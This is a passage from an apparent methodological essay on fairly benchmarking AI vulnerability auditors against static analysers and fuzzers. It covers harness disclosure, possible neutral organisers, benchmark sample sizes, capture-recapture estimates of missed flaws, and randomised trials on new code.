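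The researchers should disclose the whole harness of each AI auditor. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models on 100 programming tasks. Each model used three harnesses, from a minimal one with no error recovery to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

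| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Each model comes first with one of the harnesses. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

That ratio would probably be lower in a less selective test. The researchers chose three models of similar ability, which keeps the variance between models small, and included a deliberately bare harness, which raises the variance between harnesses. With only 100 tasks, the gaps between the models could also be due to chance. The tasks involved fixing software, not finding security flaws, but the choice of harness probably matters for AI auditors too, since Opus 5 found more flaws in VulnBench 2.0 without Claude Code's review command than with it.

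Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "harness card" that includes the model's tools, its budget, how the harness selects and compresses what the model sees, and how it checks the output. To compare models, they recommend either using one harness for all of them or testing every model with every harness. A test of AI auditors against older tools can instead compare complete products, as long as the researchers attribute the results to the product and not to the model. The researchers also need to describe the older tools' setup in similar detail. Half of the fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed didn't specify which sample inputs the fuzzers started from, and a quarter didn't state how many processor cores they used.

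### Who could run the test

The organisers should have no product in the test, so that they have less reason to choose flaws or rules that suit one tool. They would also need permission to publish results from commercial tools whose licences forbid it.

NIST has the most relevant experience. Seventeen toolmakers took part in its sixth exposition, up from nine in 2008, probably in part because it wasn't a contest. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI* states that the purpose is not to choose the "best" tools, and *SATE V Report*, by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, describes the aim as providing a method that others can use to assess tools. NIST gave the tools aliases, so readers can see that Tool C found 17 of Wireshark's 75 flaws but not which product Tool C is. The sixth exposition tested only static analysers.

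The toolmakers ran their tools in 2018 and 2019, but the report did not come out until June 2023. A delay like that would make results for AI auditors nearly useless, because newer models would have surpassed the ones tested.

In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests models on hidden data so that their makers can't train on it. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add tasks and invites outsiders to submit datasets, so a research group could in principle submit a set of undisclosed flaws. But the programme tests models, and a test of AI auditors would also have to include their harnesses.

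As of December 2026, neither NIST nor any other neutral body seems to have announced a test comparing AI auditors with static analysers and fuzzers. The AI Cyber Challenge had a neutral organiser, but it compared AI-assisted systems only with one another.

### How many flaws the benchmark needs

Suppose the 16 to 12 split between Snyk Code and Opus 5 in VulnBench 2.0 reflects a real difference, so that Snyk Code is the one that finds four in every seven discordant flaws (p = 0.571). The standard formula for McNemar's test gives the number of discordant flaws, D, that a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level:

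D = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The numerator is 1.948 and the denominator is 0.0051, so D, the number of discordant flaws needed, is about 382. In VulnBench 2.0, 26% of the flaws were discordant, so a benchmark with the same share would need about 1,470 flaws in total.

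A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. If the tools were equally good, each would win about 191 of the 382 discordant flaws, and one of them would win more than 210 only about 5% of the time. If Snyk Code really wins four in seven, it would win 218 on average, which is only slightly above 210, and would pass 210 about 80% of the time.

Bigger differences need far fewer flaws:

| True split among discordant flaws | Discordant flaws needed | Total flaws needed |
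|---|---|---|
| 16 to 12 | 382 | 1,470 |
| 3 to 2 | 194 | 750 |
| 2 to 1 | 68 | 260 |
| 3 to 1 | 29 | 110 |

VulnBench 2.0 is therefore about the right size for detecting a 3 to 1 split. Whether it is too small depends on how large a difference would change someone's decision. A split of 16 to 12 is a gap of less than four percentage points in recall, and many teams would choose on price or speed at that point. But detecting a 3 to 1 split separately in each of its 14 classes would take about 110 flaws per class, or again about 1,500 in total.

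These totals are probably too low, because flaws in the same application tend to resemble one another. With five flaws per application and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.4, so the benchmark would need about 2,100 flaws.

Collecting the flaws would be much harder than paying for the model. Yang and colleagues automated most of the collection and still got only 265 cases from nine projects, using fixes from an 18-month period. At VulnBench 2.0's prices, one run of Opus 5 on 1,470 flaws would cost about $2,250, and ten runs $22,500.

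### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between tools can help estimate how many flaws a pooled list leaves out. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. Opus 5 found 85 flaws in VulnBench 2.0, and Snyk Code found 73 of them, or 86%. If Snyk Code finds 86% of all flaws, the 89 it found imply a total of about 104. In general, the estimate is the product of the two tools' counts divided by the number of flaws both found, which here is 89 × 85 ÷ 73.

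The two tools found 101 flaws between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about three. They missed seven on the benchmark's list, which also left out some real flaws.

The formula assumes that the tools are independent, meaning that Snyk Code is as likely to find a flaw that Opus 5 missed as one that Opus 5 found. In practice, some flaws are easy for both tools and others are hard for both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In NIST's results, tools E and H each found 12 flaws in Wireshark, 10 of them the same. The formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 14 flaws, but there were at least 75.

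Tools that specialise in different flaws cause the opposite error, since their small overlap makes the estimate too high. The estimate also depends on how researchers record the overlap. Big Sleep and Fuzzilli found 45 and 37 vulnerabilities in V8. If 16 were the same, as Groß's lower estimate implies, the formula gives a total of 104, including 38 that neither tool found. If 31 were the same, it gives 54, including three that neither found.

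The estimate is more trustworthy when the methods differ greatly, such as a fuzzer and a human reviewer, because they are less likely to miss the same flaws. With three or more methods, statisticians can also estimate some of the dependence between them. But no version of the formula can count flaws that none of the methods could find. The estimate is best treated as a rough minimum when the tools are similar, and researchers should publish it with the overlap in findings used to calculate it.

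### Running both tools on new code

A benchmark consists of flaws that somebody has already found. It can't show how many new flaws a tool catches each month once it has cleared the backlog of old ones, whether developers fix what it reports, or whether attackers end up with fewer flaws to use. To learn these things, researchers need to run the tools side by side on new code in software that people use.

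Google's record for V8 comes closest to a decisive comparison, but a quick fix prompted by one tool can remove a flaw before the other tool checks the code. Researchers could avoid this by saving a copy of each change and running every tool on the saved copy, while developers still received each report immediately. The researchers would also have to record flaws that both tools missed and that someone else, such as an outside researcher or a team investigating an attack, found later.

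A randomised trial could show whether adding an AI audit leaves fewer flaws in the code. Every change would go through static analysis and fuzzing, and a random half would also go through an AI audit. The researchers would count the flaws found later in each half. If the AI audit halved the number of flaws that remained, the later finds would split 2 to 1 between the unaudited and audited halves, and by the formula above the trial would need about 68 finds in total. Developers who learn from the AI auditor's findings might write safer code in the unaudited half, which would hide some of the benefit. Randomising whole projects would avoid that, but the trial would need many more projects.

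The trial could take years, because flaws that reviewers miss can go unnoticed for years. Counting only flaws that attackers exploit would take even longer. At the 1.3% exploitation rate that VulnCheck reported for AI-found vulnerabilities, researchers would need more than 5,000 published flaws to get 68 exploited ones. Counting every flaw found later is more practical, but it gives trivial and dangerous flaws the same weight unless researchers also grade severity.
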